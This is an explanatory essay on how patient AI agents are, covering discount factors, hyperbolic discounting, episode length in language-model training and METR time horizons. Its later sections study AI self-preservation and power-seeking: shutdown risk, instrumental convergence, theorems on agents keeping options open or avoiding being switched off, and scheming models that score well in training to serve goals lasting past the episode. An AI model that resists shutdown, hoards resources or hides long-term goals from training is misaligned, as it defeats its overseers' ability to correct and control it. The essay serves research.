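# How patient AI agents are: training discounts, learned time preferences and effective discount rates

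## What patience and discounting mean for an artificial agent

An agent's patience is the weight it gives to later outcomes compared with equally good earlier ones. Economists measure it in people by asking them to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. The concept also applies to artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions to achieve some result, whether they play a video game, trade on a market or write software. A very patient agent gives up a gain today for a slightly larger one in ten years, while a very impatient agent takes whatever gain is available immediately.

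Many artificial agents are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the program acts and receives numerical rewards, and an algorithm adjusts it to collect more of them. The training code usually contains a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains why this number can differ from the agent's patience. For economists, the discount factor describes a person's willingness to trade present for future consumption, and they try to estimate it. In reinforcement learning, it also keeps endless sums of reward finite and helps the learning calculation settle on one answer, so engineers often treat it as a setting to tune. An engineer might lower it from 0.999 to 0.99 because training had become unstable, without considering how much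 the agent should value later rewards.

The discount factor also applies only during training, when an algorithm uses it to update the agent's parameters. Developers then usually freeze the parameters and deploy the agent. It may then behave as if it discounted at the rate in the code or at a quite different one, and finding out which requires looking at its choices. The rate that best describes those choices, whatever produces them, is its effective discount rate.

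### Discount factors, half-lives and horizons

The standard scheme is exponential discounting. A reward r that arrives after t steps has a present value of γᵗ × r, where γ is the discount factor (game theorists usually write δ). Each step of delay reduces the value by the same proportion. With γ = 0.99, that proportion is 1%, so a reward of 100 has a present value of 99 after one step, about 98 after two and about 37 after a hundred.

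Economists more often quote a discount rate, a percentage per unit of time, where a higher rate means less patience. The discount factor γ equals 1/(1 + rate), so a factor of 0.99 corresponds to a rate of about 1.01% per step. The half-life is the delay at which a reward has lost half its value. It equals ln 2 / ln(1/γ), or about 69 steps when γ is 0.99. The effective horizon is the sum of the weights on all future steps, 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. An agent that expects one unit of reward at every step forever therefore values the stream at 100 units, as much as an agent with no discounting would value the next 100 steps.

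The horizon is only a rule of thumb, since about 37% of the total weight at γ = 0.99 still lies beyond step 100. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) sets the horizon at the point where half of the weight is used up, which for exponential discounting is the half-life, and calls 1/(1−γ) the "quasi-horizon". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) leaves open what fraction of the weight may be ignored. On that definition, an agent with γ = 0.99 has a horizon of 299 steps if the last 5% is ignored and 459 steps if the last 1% is. Statements about how far ahead the same agent looks can therefore differ by a factor of six or so, depending on the definition used.

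| Discount factor per step | Half-life in steps | Effective horizon in steps | Horizon if a step is a second | Horizon if a step is a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 10 seconds | 10 days |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 | 20 seconds | 20 days |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 100 days |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | about 17 minutes | 2.7 years |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 10,000 | about 2.8 hours | 27 years |

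A discount factor applies per step, so we need to know how long a step lasts to convert it to hours or years. At γ = 0.99, an agent that acts once a day has a horizon of over three months. An agent that acts once a second has a horizon of under two minutes, so it gives almost no weight to tomorrow's rewards even though its factor is close to 1. To match a person who discounts the future at 5% a year, an agent that acts once a day would need a factor of about 0.99987, and one that acts once a second would need about 0.9999999985.

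If designers set γ to 1, so that the agent counts all rewards equally, the agent may put off collecting a reward forever. In Hutter's example, an agent receives nothing until it chooses to stop, and stopping at step k gives it a single reward of (k−1)/k, which is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Waiting always increases the reward slightly, so an agent with no discounting and no final step waits forever and collects nothing. A deadline or some discounting would make it stop. With γ = 0.99, steps 10 and 11 tie exactly as the best time to stop.

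### Hyperbolic discounting and changes of mind

People and animals seem to discount hyperbolically rather than exponentially. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, cite many experiments in which humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons value a reward A after a delay D at A/(1+kD), where k sets how steep the curve is. The curve falls fast at first and then flattens, so an extra day of waiting reduces the value of a reward due today much more than that of a reward due in a year.

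Their example is an offer of 1 million dollars today or 1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million. If the choice is between 1 million in 365 days and 1.1 million in 366, many of the same people would wait for the larger sum. With k = 0.2 per day, tomorrow's 1.1 million has a present value of about 917,000 dollars, so the agent prefers the million today. When the payments are a year away, the million has a present value of about 13,500 dollars and the 1.1 million about 14,800, so the agent prefers the larger sum. The two offers have equal value when the earlier payment is five days away, so an agent with this curve would plan to wait, keep that plan for 360 days, and drop it in the last five.

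Exponential discounting cannot produce such a switch. At γ = 0.9 per day, $1.1 million tomorrow is worth $990,000 now, which is less than $1 million today. Moving both payments back by a year multiplies both values by the same factor, so the $1 million is still worth more. Fedus and colleagues credit the economist Robert Strotz with the general result, from 1955, that among rules that count delay from the present, only the exponential one never reverses a choice as time passes.

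A designer can also attach discount weights to dates rather than to delays from the present, so that the reward at step k carries the same weight whenever the agent considers it. Leike's agents discount this way, and Hutter shows that a weight of roughly 1/k² on step k gives an agent whose horizon grows in proportion to its age. At step 1,000 it looks about 1,000 steps ahead, and it never abandons a plan merely because time has passed. An agent can therefore grow more patient and remain consistent, and a fixed horizon is a design choice.

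### Why an agent might prefer sooner

Suppose an agent takes 100 dollars today over 110 dollars in a year. It may simply care less about what happens later, which is called pure time preference. It may see a 15% chance that the later payment never arrives, which lowers the expected value of that payment to 93.50 dollars. It may have an investment that returns 12%, which would turn 100 dollars today into 112 in a year. Or it may expect to be much richer in a year and have less use for the money then. The choice is the same in every case, so a discount rate calculated from it doesn't separate these reasons.

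These reasons respond to different changes, though. A guarantee of payment removes the risk but doesn't change pure time preference. If the reward can't be invested, as with a finished task or an hour without pain, waiting for it forgoes no returns. To predict how an agent will act in new circumstances, we need to know which reason explained its earlier choice. A question about money is a poor way to find out, because a perfectly patient agent with access to a bank should still take a smaller, earlier sum whenever interest would make it grow larger than the later one.

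People can and do switch artificial agents off, so an agent may not be there to collect a later reward. Suppose an agent faces a 10% chance of permanent shutdown each year and gets no rewards after shutdown. The probability that it is still running after t years is 0.9ᵗ, so a reward t years away has an expected value of 0.9ᵗ times its size. This is exponential discounting with a factor of 0.9 a year, although the agent has no preference for sooner rewards as such. The half-life is 6.6 years and the horizon is 10 years. More generally, Fedus and colleagues state that a constant, known risk λ per unit of time, which they call the hazard rate, corresponds to a discount factor of e^(−λ). The discount factor is then the probability of surviving each step.

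The discount factors for shutdown risk and pure time preference multiply. If the same agent also has a pure time preference with a yearly factor of 0.99, its combined factor is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, which gives a horizon of about 9.2 years. Removing the pure time preference would lengthen the horizon only to 10 years, while removing the shutdown risk would lengthen it to 100. When shutdown risk is substantial, it may account for nearly all of an agent's apparent impatience.

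The equivalence holds only when the agent has to be running to receive its rewards and the risk of shutdown is fixed. An agent whose goal is that a certain forest still stands in fifty years does not lose that outcome by being off when the date arrives, although it does lose the chance to help. If the agent's own actions can change the odds of shutdown, it also has to weigh those odds, and a discount factor no longer describes its situation.

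Agents may also be unsure how large the risk is, and this uncertainty produces hyperbolic discounting. Peter Sozou made this argument in a 1998 paper that Fedus and colleagues build on. Suppose an agent thinks its yearly shutdown risk is equally likely to be 2% or 30%. It has an 84% chance of surviving the first year, so it discounts that year by 16%. It discounts the step from year ten to year eleven by only about 3%, because if it is still running after ten years, the risk is almost certainly the lower one. The discount rate therefore falls with delay, as in the hyperbolic curve. If the agent's belief about the hazard rate is instead an exponential distribution with mean k, its expected probability of surviving to time t is exactly 1/(1+kt). *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives a wider family of such curves from a more flexible description of the agent's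 uncertainty.

This is a reasonable explanation for a falling discount rate, but it does not justify every change of mind. An agent that reasons this way and reaches day 365 has learned something about the risk by surviving. Once it updates its estimate, it ranks the payments on days 365 and 366 as it did a year earlier and waits as planned. To abandon the plan, it has to return to its original estimate each morning and ignore the evidence of its survival. Asking an agent about near and distant choices on one occasion therefore cannot distinguish sensible caution from inconsistency; the same choice has to be put to it again later.

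### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

People discussing how far ahead AI systems look often conflate four things. The first is the training discount, which is the discount factor in the objective developers use to train the agent. It shapes which behaviour training reinforces, but the previous pages give reasons not to equate it with patience.

Episode length also limits which rewards count, separately from the discount factor γ. An episode is the stretch of behaviour over which training adds up rewards, such as one game or one attempt at a task. Leike writes that an agent with a finite horizon of m steps "does not care what happens after time step m". If an agent is trained with γ = 1 on 200-step episodes, a reward at step 200 counts in full and a reward at step 201 doesn't count at all. With γ = 0.99 and no end to the episode, a reward at step 200 has a weight of only 0.13, but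 a reward at step 201 has nearly the same weight, and the weights keep shrinking gradually after that. With γ = 0.99 and 20-step episodes, the discount hardly matters, because the final step still has 82% of full weight and later steps have none. A report that developers trained a system "without discounting" therefore doesn't establish whether anything beyond the end of a short task counted.

An agent's own time preference, if it has one, is a property of the trained agent. Its effective discount rate is evidence about that preference, but it also reflects risk, returns and anything else that affects the agent's choices. An agent could also have learned a fixed routine that happens to bring in late rewards, without comparing early and late outcomes. Researchers have asked language models to choose between sooner and later sums of money and computed discount rates from the answers. These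 rates summarise the answers but do not by themselves establish why the models gave them.

The final quantity is the length of task an agent can complete. METR, which evaluates AI models, publishes a widely quoted "time horizon" for many leading systems, but the name is easy to misread. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. For o3, which OpenAI released in 2025, the figure was about 110 minutes, and newer models have gone well past that. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

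A time horizon does not measure how much a model values the future. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the figure describes the difficulty of a task, and that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems in a row still count as one-hour problems. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of the method, reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use than for software work, partly because models see poorly. This gap is weak evidence that models are less patient when they use a computer visually. Time horizons are also an uneven scale of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although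 both are tenfold increases.

An agent's patience doesn't always match its ability. A crude program trained with γ = 0.9999 may give great weight to distant rewards but be unable to get them, while a highly capable one may finish a project that would take a person two days and place no value on anything that happens after it delivers the result. Patience and ability are somewhat connected, because long projects often require an agent to pass up quick payoffs along the way, but a model can learn to do that within a task without valuing what comes after it.

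Researchers disagree about how the four relate in practice, and three views recur in the literature. The first is that training fixes how far ahead an agent looks, so an agent rewarded only for results within a certain window will not sacrifice those results for anything later. The second is that sufficiently capable agents become patient whatever their final goals, because an agent can reach nearly any goal more easily if it first builds up resources and keeps itself running. The third is that language models have no settled time preference of their own, and that their choices between sooner and later depend on the wording of the question and the character they are playing.

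## The view that training fixes how far ahead an agent looks

Reinforcement learning changes an agent's parameters in response to rewards, so an outcome can shape the agent only if some training reward depends on it. This is the basis for the view that an agent gives weight to the future only as far ahead as its training rewards reached. Suppose training scores a trading program on its total profit over a single day. The program gets the same score whether its trades leave the firm sound or ruined a week later, so training gives it no reason to prefer a sound firm. If protecting the firm even slightly reduces the day's profit, training makes the program less likely to protect it.

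In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe the extreme case, myopic reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises only the reward of the present step. Such an agent has no incentive to carry out long-term plans or to accept a loss now for a gain later. They suggest that it might therefore be less prone to some of the safety problems they list, such as stopping people from switching it off, because such behaviour may take several steps to pay off. The drawback is that the person giving the rewards has to work out which actions will lead to good results, and remains responsible for avoiding long-term harm.

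### How a later reward changes an earlier action

Most training makes an agent look more than one step ahead, but not forever. It aims to increase the return, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on). An agent has to act before it has seen all these rewards, so many algorithms estimate the return from each situation. This estimate is the situation's value, and the algorithms improve it with an equation that Richard Bellman published in 1957. In the equation, a situation's value equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next situation, for the action that makes this total largest. A Bellman update replaces the old estimate with this total.

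Rawat gives an example small enough to check by hand. A manager runs a bus engine with either low or high mileage. Keeping a low-mileage engine yields 1 per period, and there is a 50% chance that its mileage will be high in the next period. Keeping a high-mileage engine yields 0.2, and its mileage stays high. Replacing the engine costs 0.5 and guarantees low mileage in the next period. The discount factor is 0.9.

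Both values start at 0. The first update gives the low-mileage engine a value of 1 and the high-mileage engine a value of 0.2, because keeping the engine brings the better immediate reward in both cases. At the second update, replacing a high-mileage engine has a value of −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.40, and keeping it has a value of 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38. Replacement is now slightly better because the estimate includes what a fresh engine earns one period later. At the third update, replacement has a value of 0.89 and keeping has a value of 0.56. Further updates bring the values to about 5.34 for the low-mileage engine and 4.31 for the high-mileage engine, and replacement remains the better choice at high mileage.

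Each update carries a reward back by one step and multiplies it by γ. With γ = 0.5, the manager never replaces the engine. At high mileage, replacing it has a value of 0.23, compared with 0.40 for keeping it. Replacement becomes worthwhile only when γ is above about 0.61. At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away adds less than 1% of its size to the value of the current action, and random variation in nearer rewards can easily hide a difference that small.

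The end of an episode has a stronger effect, because the algorithm gives everything after it a value of 0. If each episode lasts one period, the manager pays 0.5 for a new engine and never earns anything from it, so replacement is a mistake at any γ. If each episode lasts two periods, replacement is worthwhile only when γ is above 0.875.

### Why a higher γ does not always favour the later reward

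*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two branches. The left branch gives a reward of 10 at once. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, so its return is 50γ − 50γ², where γ is the discount factor. This is more than 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A moderately patient agent therefore chooses the right branch, because it counts much of the 50 and rather less of the loss that follows. A very impatient agent takes the 10 because it gives too little weight to the 50, and a very patient one does so because it counts the loss almost in full.

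In the second example, the left branch again has a return of 10, but the right branch leads to a jackpot with a return of 200γ⁴. As γ rises, the agent switches branches once, at about 0.47, and chooses the jackpot at every higher value.

| Discount factor | Left branch | Right branch: 0, 50, −50 | Right branch: jackpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 10.5 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
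| 0.7 | 10 | 10.5 | 48.02 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | 131.22 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0 | 200 |

An agent with a longer horizon counts later costs as well as later benefits. Someone who sees an agent take the 10 in the first example can't tell whether its discount factor is 0.2 or 0.9.

### Two readings of the discount factor

For economists, γ describes a person's preferences. Tjalling Koopmans derived it in 1960 from conditions that Rawat summarises as stationarity and impatience. Stationarity means that preferences depend on relative delays, not calendar dates. Impatience means preferring the earlier of two otherwise equal rewards. Together, these conditions imply exponential discounting with a single factor between 0 and 1.

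Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that a rational agent need not discount in this way. He starts from seven axioms, four of which are standard in the theory of choice under risk. The others include a mild form of impatience and dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to rank its plans the same way before and after it takes the next action. The axioms lead to an equation much like Bellman's, except that the discount factor can vary with the situation and the action. It can exceed 1 for some of these, as long as there is discounting in the long run.

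Pitis gives the example of an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. The low path has a value of 100, the middle one 0 and the high one 50, and the agent can jump down a level but can't climb back. These values don't seem irrational, yet if an engineer chooses γ = 0.9 and sets rewards to fit the agent's best behaviour, the rewards imply the wrong values for two of the paths and rank those two in the wrong order. Pitis shows that the same happens for every γ below 1. His axioms therefore allow preferences that no fixed discount rate can express, as well as those that one can.

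Engineers usually choose γ for other reasons. Each round of Bellman updates multiplies the largest error in the value estimates by at most γ. Guaranteeing that the error falls to 1% of its starting size takes 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and about 4,600 at γ = 0.999. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) add in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that the updates become much noisier as γ approaches 1, which makes training slow and unstable. The values are also sensitive to small changes in γ. Pitis points out that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant stream of rewards by over 10%.

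An engineer who wants the largest total reward may therefore do better with a γ below 1. Samiei and colleagues trained simple agents with ten discount factors between 0.5 and 1 and scored them mainly on total reward, counting late rewards in full. The agents learned better with some discounting. When the task was to gather 40 items scattered over a grid, the best factors had effective horizons of 16 and 32 steps, although an episode could last 5,000. In a task with a large reward that expired after a time limit, the best horizon was 128 steps.

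The engineer's reason for choosing γ doesn't affect the argument about training, because the update multiplies later rewards by γ either way. What the rewards measure matters much more. Pitis proves that the same behaviour can be made optimal at any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, given a suitable reward function. In the engine example, we could set γ to 0 and pay the manager the long-run values at γ = 0.9, which are 4.31 for replacing a high-mileage engine and 4.08 for keeping it. A manager who considers only the immediate payment would then replace the engine, just as a far-sighted one does. Something similar happens when people reward each action according to where they expect it to lead. The view is therefore plausible only if "as far as the training rewards reached" includes any forecasts that went into the rewards.

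### Agents with other discount functions

Engineers can choose the shape of the discount curve as well as its rate. Fedus and colleagues built an agent that discounts hyperbolically. A hyperbolic curve is an average of exponential ones, so the agent learns several values for each action, each with a different γ, and acts on their weighted sum. The team also found that learning over several horizons at once often improved scores on Atari games, whether or not the agent discounted hyperbolically.

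Moghimi and colleagues identify a flaw in this design. With k = 1 in the hyperbolic formula, the first step of delay halves a reward, while the tenth reduces it by only an eleventh. The best action in a given situation therefore depends on how much time has passed, but Fedus and colleagues' agent applies the same rule throughout. An agent that kept track of time did better on the same set of games. Moghimi and colleagues also show that the effect of the curve's shape depends on the agent's attitude to risk. In a small grid with six targets at increasing distances, switching from exponential discounting at γ = 0.8 to hyperbolic discounting moves a risk-neutral agent from the second target to the first. It moves a moderately risk-averse agent from the third to the fifth, because the hyperbolic curve is steeper early on and flatter later.

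Samiei and colleagues let an agent learn how to weight its different discount factors in each situation, so no single number in its code describes its patience. In two tasks, the weights settled in most runs on factors that had worked well for that task when used alone. In a third task, this happened in fewer than half of the runs.

All these agents choose actions by comparing discounted values, so a designer who changes the discount function directly changes what they choose. Language models usually generate text without calculating such values, so a discount can affect them only through what training reinforces.

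### Discounting and episode length in language models

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which involves no rewards, and then apply reinforcement learning. In one widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times and each attempt is scored. The algorithm makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. *Learning When to Think* (2026) notes that GRPO normally has no discount. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all software for training language models sets the discount factor γ to 1, and researchers rarely try other values. A response always ends, so the sum of rewards stays finite without discounting. If the only reward comes at the end and isn't discounted, the first word of a response gets as much credit as the last.

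The reward then covers only what happens before the episode ends. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes the usual setup for agents that use tools. In each turn, the model writes out its reasoning, takes an action such as calling a tool, and receives the result. After the last turn, it gives a final answer and the interaction stops. *TRACE* (2026) explains that the reward usually comes only at that point, for instance from an automatic check of the answer. What happens to the answer afterwards does not affect the score.

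Episodes have grown longer as developers moved from single responses to tasks with many turns, such as coding and browsing the web. The definition in *Self-Credit* sets no limit on the number of turns. An episode of 200 turns at 30 seconds each would last 100 minutes, and slower tools could make it last days. METR's time horizons measure how long people take to do a task, so they can't be used to work out how long training episodes are.

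Longer episodes make it harder to tell which actions earned the final reward, according to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026). *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys many attempts to solve this problem, several of which assign credit to each turn separately. This helps the model learn which turns were useful, but it doesn't by itself make anything after the final answer count toward the reward.

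What counts as a step matters if developers do use a γ below 1. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) observes that common methods treat every token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action, and proposes passing long-range credit between whole turns instead. In an episode of 30 turns with 500 tokens each, a γ of 0.99 per turn leaves the final reward with about 75% of its weight at the first turn. The same γ applied per token leaves it with less than 10⁻⁶⁵ of its weight at the first token, so the opening moves receive practically no credit for success.

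Some developers discount deliberately, because training with γ = 1 gives a model no reason to finish quickly. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* describes an agent trained with a discount. Step i of a successful T-step attempt receives the final reward multiplied by γ^(T−i). If γ were 0.95, the first step would receive 63% of the reward in a 10-step success but only 8% in a 50-step one, so training would reinforce the shorter route much more strongly.

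The effect on accuracy depends on the task and the strength of the discount. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that discounted models gave shorter responses and were as accurate as undiscounted ones. However, the researchers tried several discount factors and reported the run with the shortest responses among those that had kept their accuracy in training, so the result is better evidence that a harmless discount existed than that a typical one would be harmless. *ProCredit* (2026) compared γ = 0.95 with γ = 1 on tasks with many turns. At 0.95, each additional turn reduces the rewards after it by 5%, which the paper calls a length tax. The discounted models used fewer turns at every difficulty level and lost accuracy mainly on medium and hard tasks.

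These discounts apply to tokens or turns, not to time in the outside world. A tool call uses one turn whether it takes a second or a day. So learning to be brief doesn't teach a model to prefer money this year to money next year.

### What the view predicts for language models

If training uses γ = 1 and a single reward at the end, the view predicts that the model will be completely patient within a task and give no weight to anything after it. The model would spend 50 turns on groundwork whenever that made a correct answer more likely, and it would not mind whether the answer came at turn 10 or turn 60. It would not give up any expected score to keep a server running for use after the episode. A penalty on length would make it stop too early on hard problems, which fits the results in *ProCredit*. Longer episodes would also lengthen the model's horizon, so models rewarded for the results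 of a month's work would start to give weight to outcomes a month away.

The view doesn't clearly predict how a model will choose between 100 dollars now and 110 dollars in a year. The model receives neither sum, and its training reward depends on the grade its reply gets. If graders favour sound financial advice, a model can learn to recommend saving for retirement even though each training episode lasted a single reply. Far-sighted advice is therefore weak evidence that the model itself looks far ahead.

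### Why the training objective need not become the agent's goal

The argument so far concerns which behaviour earns reward, but an agent need not adopt the training objective as its own goal. A model that always writes working code during training might be aiming for a high score, for working code for its own sake, or for the user's success over the coming years. All three aims would earn the highest score, so the scores alone don't favour the first, which is the only one that necessarily stops mattering when the episode ends.

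This weakens the inference from the trading program. Although rewards that stop at the end of the day don't create any concern for next week, a model might acquire one from the text it learned to predict, or as a side effect of learning something else. Training would not remove that concern if it didn't reduce the day's rewards.

An agent's behaviour isn't enough to identify its goal. Leike and colleagues note that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that gives 0 for everything, and Pitis proves that the discount factor is just as hard to identify. Leike and colleagues also distinguish the reward that developers supply from the reward that an agent seems to pursue, and call the difference the reward-result gap. This gap can arise even with a correct reward function, for instance when rewards are too rare or the agent explores too little. Their examples are agents that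 fail to learn the best behaviour, but the objection here also covers agents that behave perfectly throughout training.

Defenders of the view can reply that caring about later outcomes usually loses a model some reward. A model that cares about next month will sometimes put effort into it, earn slightly less reward, and become less likely to do so again. The strength of this reply depends on how often such conflicts arise in training and whether the model acts on its concern when they do. Experiments on agents trained with short horizons can partly test this. The reply fails for a model that does well in every episode because it expects this to serve a goal that outlasts the episode. Such a model loses no reward through its long-term concern, so training does not weaken that concern.

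## The view that capable agents become patient

Many writers on AI risk expect capable agents to act with the distant future in mind even if nobody trained them to. They start from instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals find the same intermediate steps useful. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AI systems would protect themselves and their goals and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning they would appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Most of these steps require a sacrifice now for a benefit later, so an agent that takes them looks patient.

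Four other arguments also suggest that capable agents become patient. Capable agents forecast better, so they are less uncertain about distant outcomes. Training may give them goals with no time limit. If their preferences conflict over time, they have a reason to resolve the conflict. Competition may favour patient agents. The five arguments support quite different conclusions, and several have no bearing on how much an agent values the future.

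### Building up resources first

Suppose an agent wants to prove as many theorems as possible and has no deadline. It can spend its computing budget on proofs today, or invest the budget, double it within a year and spend it then. If the agent discounts at 50% a year, two theorems next year are worth 2/1.5 = 1.33 theorems now, so it invests. This agent is very impatient by human standards, with an effective horizon of three years, and it waits only because the 100% return exceeds its discount rate.

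Returns rarely stay that high. In the table below, the budget grows by 100% in the first year and then by 80%, 60%, 40%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 2%, after which it stops growing. The last two columns give the present value of spending the whole budget at the end of each year.

| Years of building | Budget | Present value at 50% a year | Present value at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
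| 1 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 3.60 | 1.60 | 3.53 |
| 3 | 5.76 | 1.71 | 5.59 |
| 4 | 8.06 | 1.59 | 7.75 |
| 5 | 9.68 | 1.27 | 9.21 |
| 6 | 10.64 | 0.93 | 10.03 |
| 7 | 11.18 | 0.65 | 10.42 |
| 8 | 11.40 | 0.44 | 10.53 |
| 9 | 11.40 | 0.30 | 10.42 |

The impatient agent builds for three years and the patient one for eight. Each stops when growth falls below its discount rate. If both had to finish by the end of year two, they would behave identically. (The example assumes that the thousandth theorem is worth as much as the first. If later theorems were worth less, both agents would spend part of the budget along the way.)

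High investment returns can also make an agent look less patient, because money it receives now can grow. If more capable agents find better investments, we would expect them to demand more to accept a later payment.

Bostrom (2012) develops the idea of instrumental convergence further in *The Superintelligent Will* and considers discounting in the notes. He imagines an agent that discounts exponentially and expands through space, where the speed of light limits how fast it can gain resources. He points out that discounting gives this agent no reason to stop expanding eventually. The present value of distant gains shrinks towards zero, but the present cost of launching one more probe in 100 million years shrinks by the same factor. When the time comes, the agent faces the same comparison as it does today.

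That comparison still includes the delay between launching a probe and collecting what it gains. If the delay is ten years, an agent that discounts at 50% a year launches the probe only if the gain is at least 58 times the resources spent on it. Bostrom accepts the general point in another note, where he lists a very high discount rate among the reasons a superintelligent system might not bother to develop a technology.

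Even a goal that sounds small can lack a deadline. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there really are 32 and that each one meets the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but if the agent loses nothing by using the resources and has no better use for its time, it keeps checking.

### Power depends on patience

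Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define a state's power as the discounted reward per step that an agent could obtain from that state, averaged across many possible reward functions. Power therefore depends partly on the discount factor γ.

In one example, each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. A dead end has a power of 1/2, the average reward of the only state available. If the agent can either stay where it is or move permanently to a second state, the power is 2/3, the expected value of the better of two random rewards. If it can visit the second state but must come back on the next step, the power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from about 0.67 to about 0.58 as the discount factor γ rises from near 0 to near 1. A very impatient agent doesn't mind having to come back, so it has no reason to prefer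 the state that offers a permanent move.

The team proved that, for every discount factor, most reward functions favour an action that keeps more options open, as long as those options include a copy of everything available after the alternative. "Most" here means that whenever a reward function favours the alternative, swapping the rewards between matching states produces one that favours keeping options open. Few environments have the exact symmetry that this proof requires.

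A more widely applicable theorem covers γ = 1, where only the long-run average reward counts. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a corridor that leads to nine other states, and can stay in any of those nine. All the rewards are random. A fully patient agent prefers to be off in one case out of ten, when the off state has the highest reward. An agent with γ = 0 compares only the rewards of the off state and the corridor, so it prefers to be off in half of all cases.

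Turner and colleagues also show that power changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, so an action that gives a fully patient agent more power does the same for a sufficiently patient one. They leave open whether such actions are optimal for most reward functions when γ is slightly below 1. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that less patient agents might gather power they can use soon rather than the lasting power that patient agents gather.

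These theorems assume how patient an agent is and derive what it will do, so they can't show that capable agents become patient. They also describe optimal behaviour, which trained agents may not reach. The link from goals to acquiring resources is also open to dispute. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* studied an agent with randomly chosen desires and found that it would tend to preserve those desires and leave less to chance, but found no similar tendency to acquire resources. Agents trained for commercial work have a narrower range of goals, though, and more money and computing power help with most things that people pay for.

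### Seeing further ahead

An agent may also neglect the future because it can't predict it. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson built an economic model of this in *Myopia and Discounting* (2017). Their agent has no time preference. It forecasts the value of a future event by imagining it, and its forecasts are right on average but contain random error. The variance of this error grows in proportion to the delay.

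A sensible agent combines a noisy forecast with what it already knows about events of that kind, and gives the forecast less weight the noisier it is. In the model, the weight on a forecast t years ahead is 1/(1 + at), where a is the error variance that each year of delay adds, divided by the variance of the true values. This is the hyperbolic curve, with a in place of k. If such events are worth 0 on average, the agent acts as if it discounted hyperbolically.

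With a = 0.2, a forecast of 100 five years ahead gets a weight of 1/2, so the agent treats the event as worth 50. An agent whose forecasts have a tenth of the error variance has a = 0.02 and treats the same event as worth 91. For an event twenty years ahead, the two values are 20 and 71. Both agents care as much about a distant event as an immediate one. The better forecaster looks more patient because it has more reason to trust its forecast.

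The estimates move towards the agent's prior expectation, which needn't be 0. If distant events of some kind are usually worth 50, an agent with a = 0.2 that forecasts a value of 20 for one five years away will raise its estimate to 35. Poor foresight then makes the agent give this event too much weight. The model therefore predicts impatience mainly about unusually good or bad outcomes.

Human planning fits this explanation fairly well. The economist Robin Hanson writes in *Long Views Are Coming* that organisations can manage modest plans over a few years but fail badly at much longer ones. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, he notes that 8% of global production goes to projects costing over a billion dollars, which usually run late, exceed their budgets and lose money overall. An organisation that avoided such projects might still care a great deal about the future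 but be realistic about its ability to plan.

Better foresight removes only the discounting that poor foresight caused. Suppose an agent also has a pure time preference of 10% a year. That preference alone would reduce the weight of an outcome five years away to 62%. With a = 0.2, the combined weight is 31%, and with a = 0.02 it is 56%. Perfect forecasts would raise it only to 62%. We would therefore expect newer language models to discount less only to the extent that poor forecasting, or something else that improves along with forecasting, explains their discounting.

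### Goals without a time limit

The arguments so far take an agent's goals as given. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether training would produce goals that extend past the end of the episode. One reason to expect this is that goals "don't come with temporal limitations by default". If a model learns to want working code, for example, nothing in that goal sets a date after which the code stops mattering. Making a model indifferent to everything after some point would take extra work, which developers may not know how to do. They also may not want to do it if they are building a system to pursue long-term projects.

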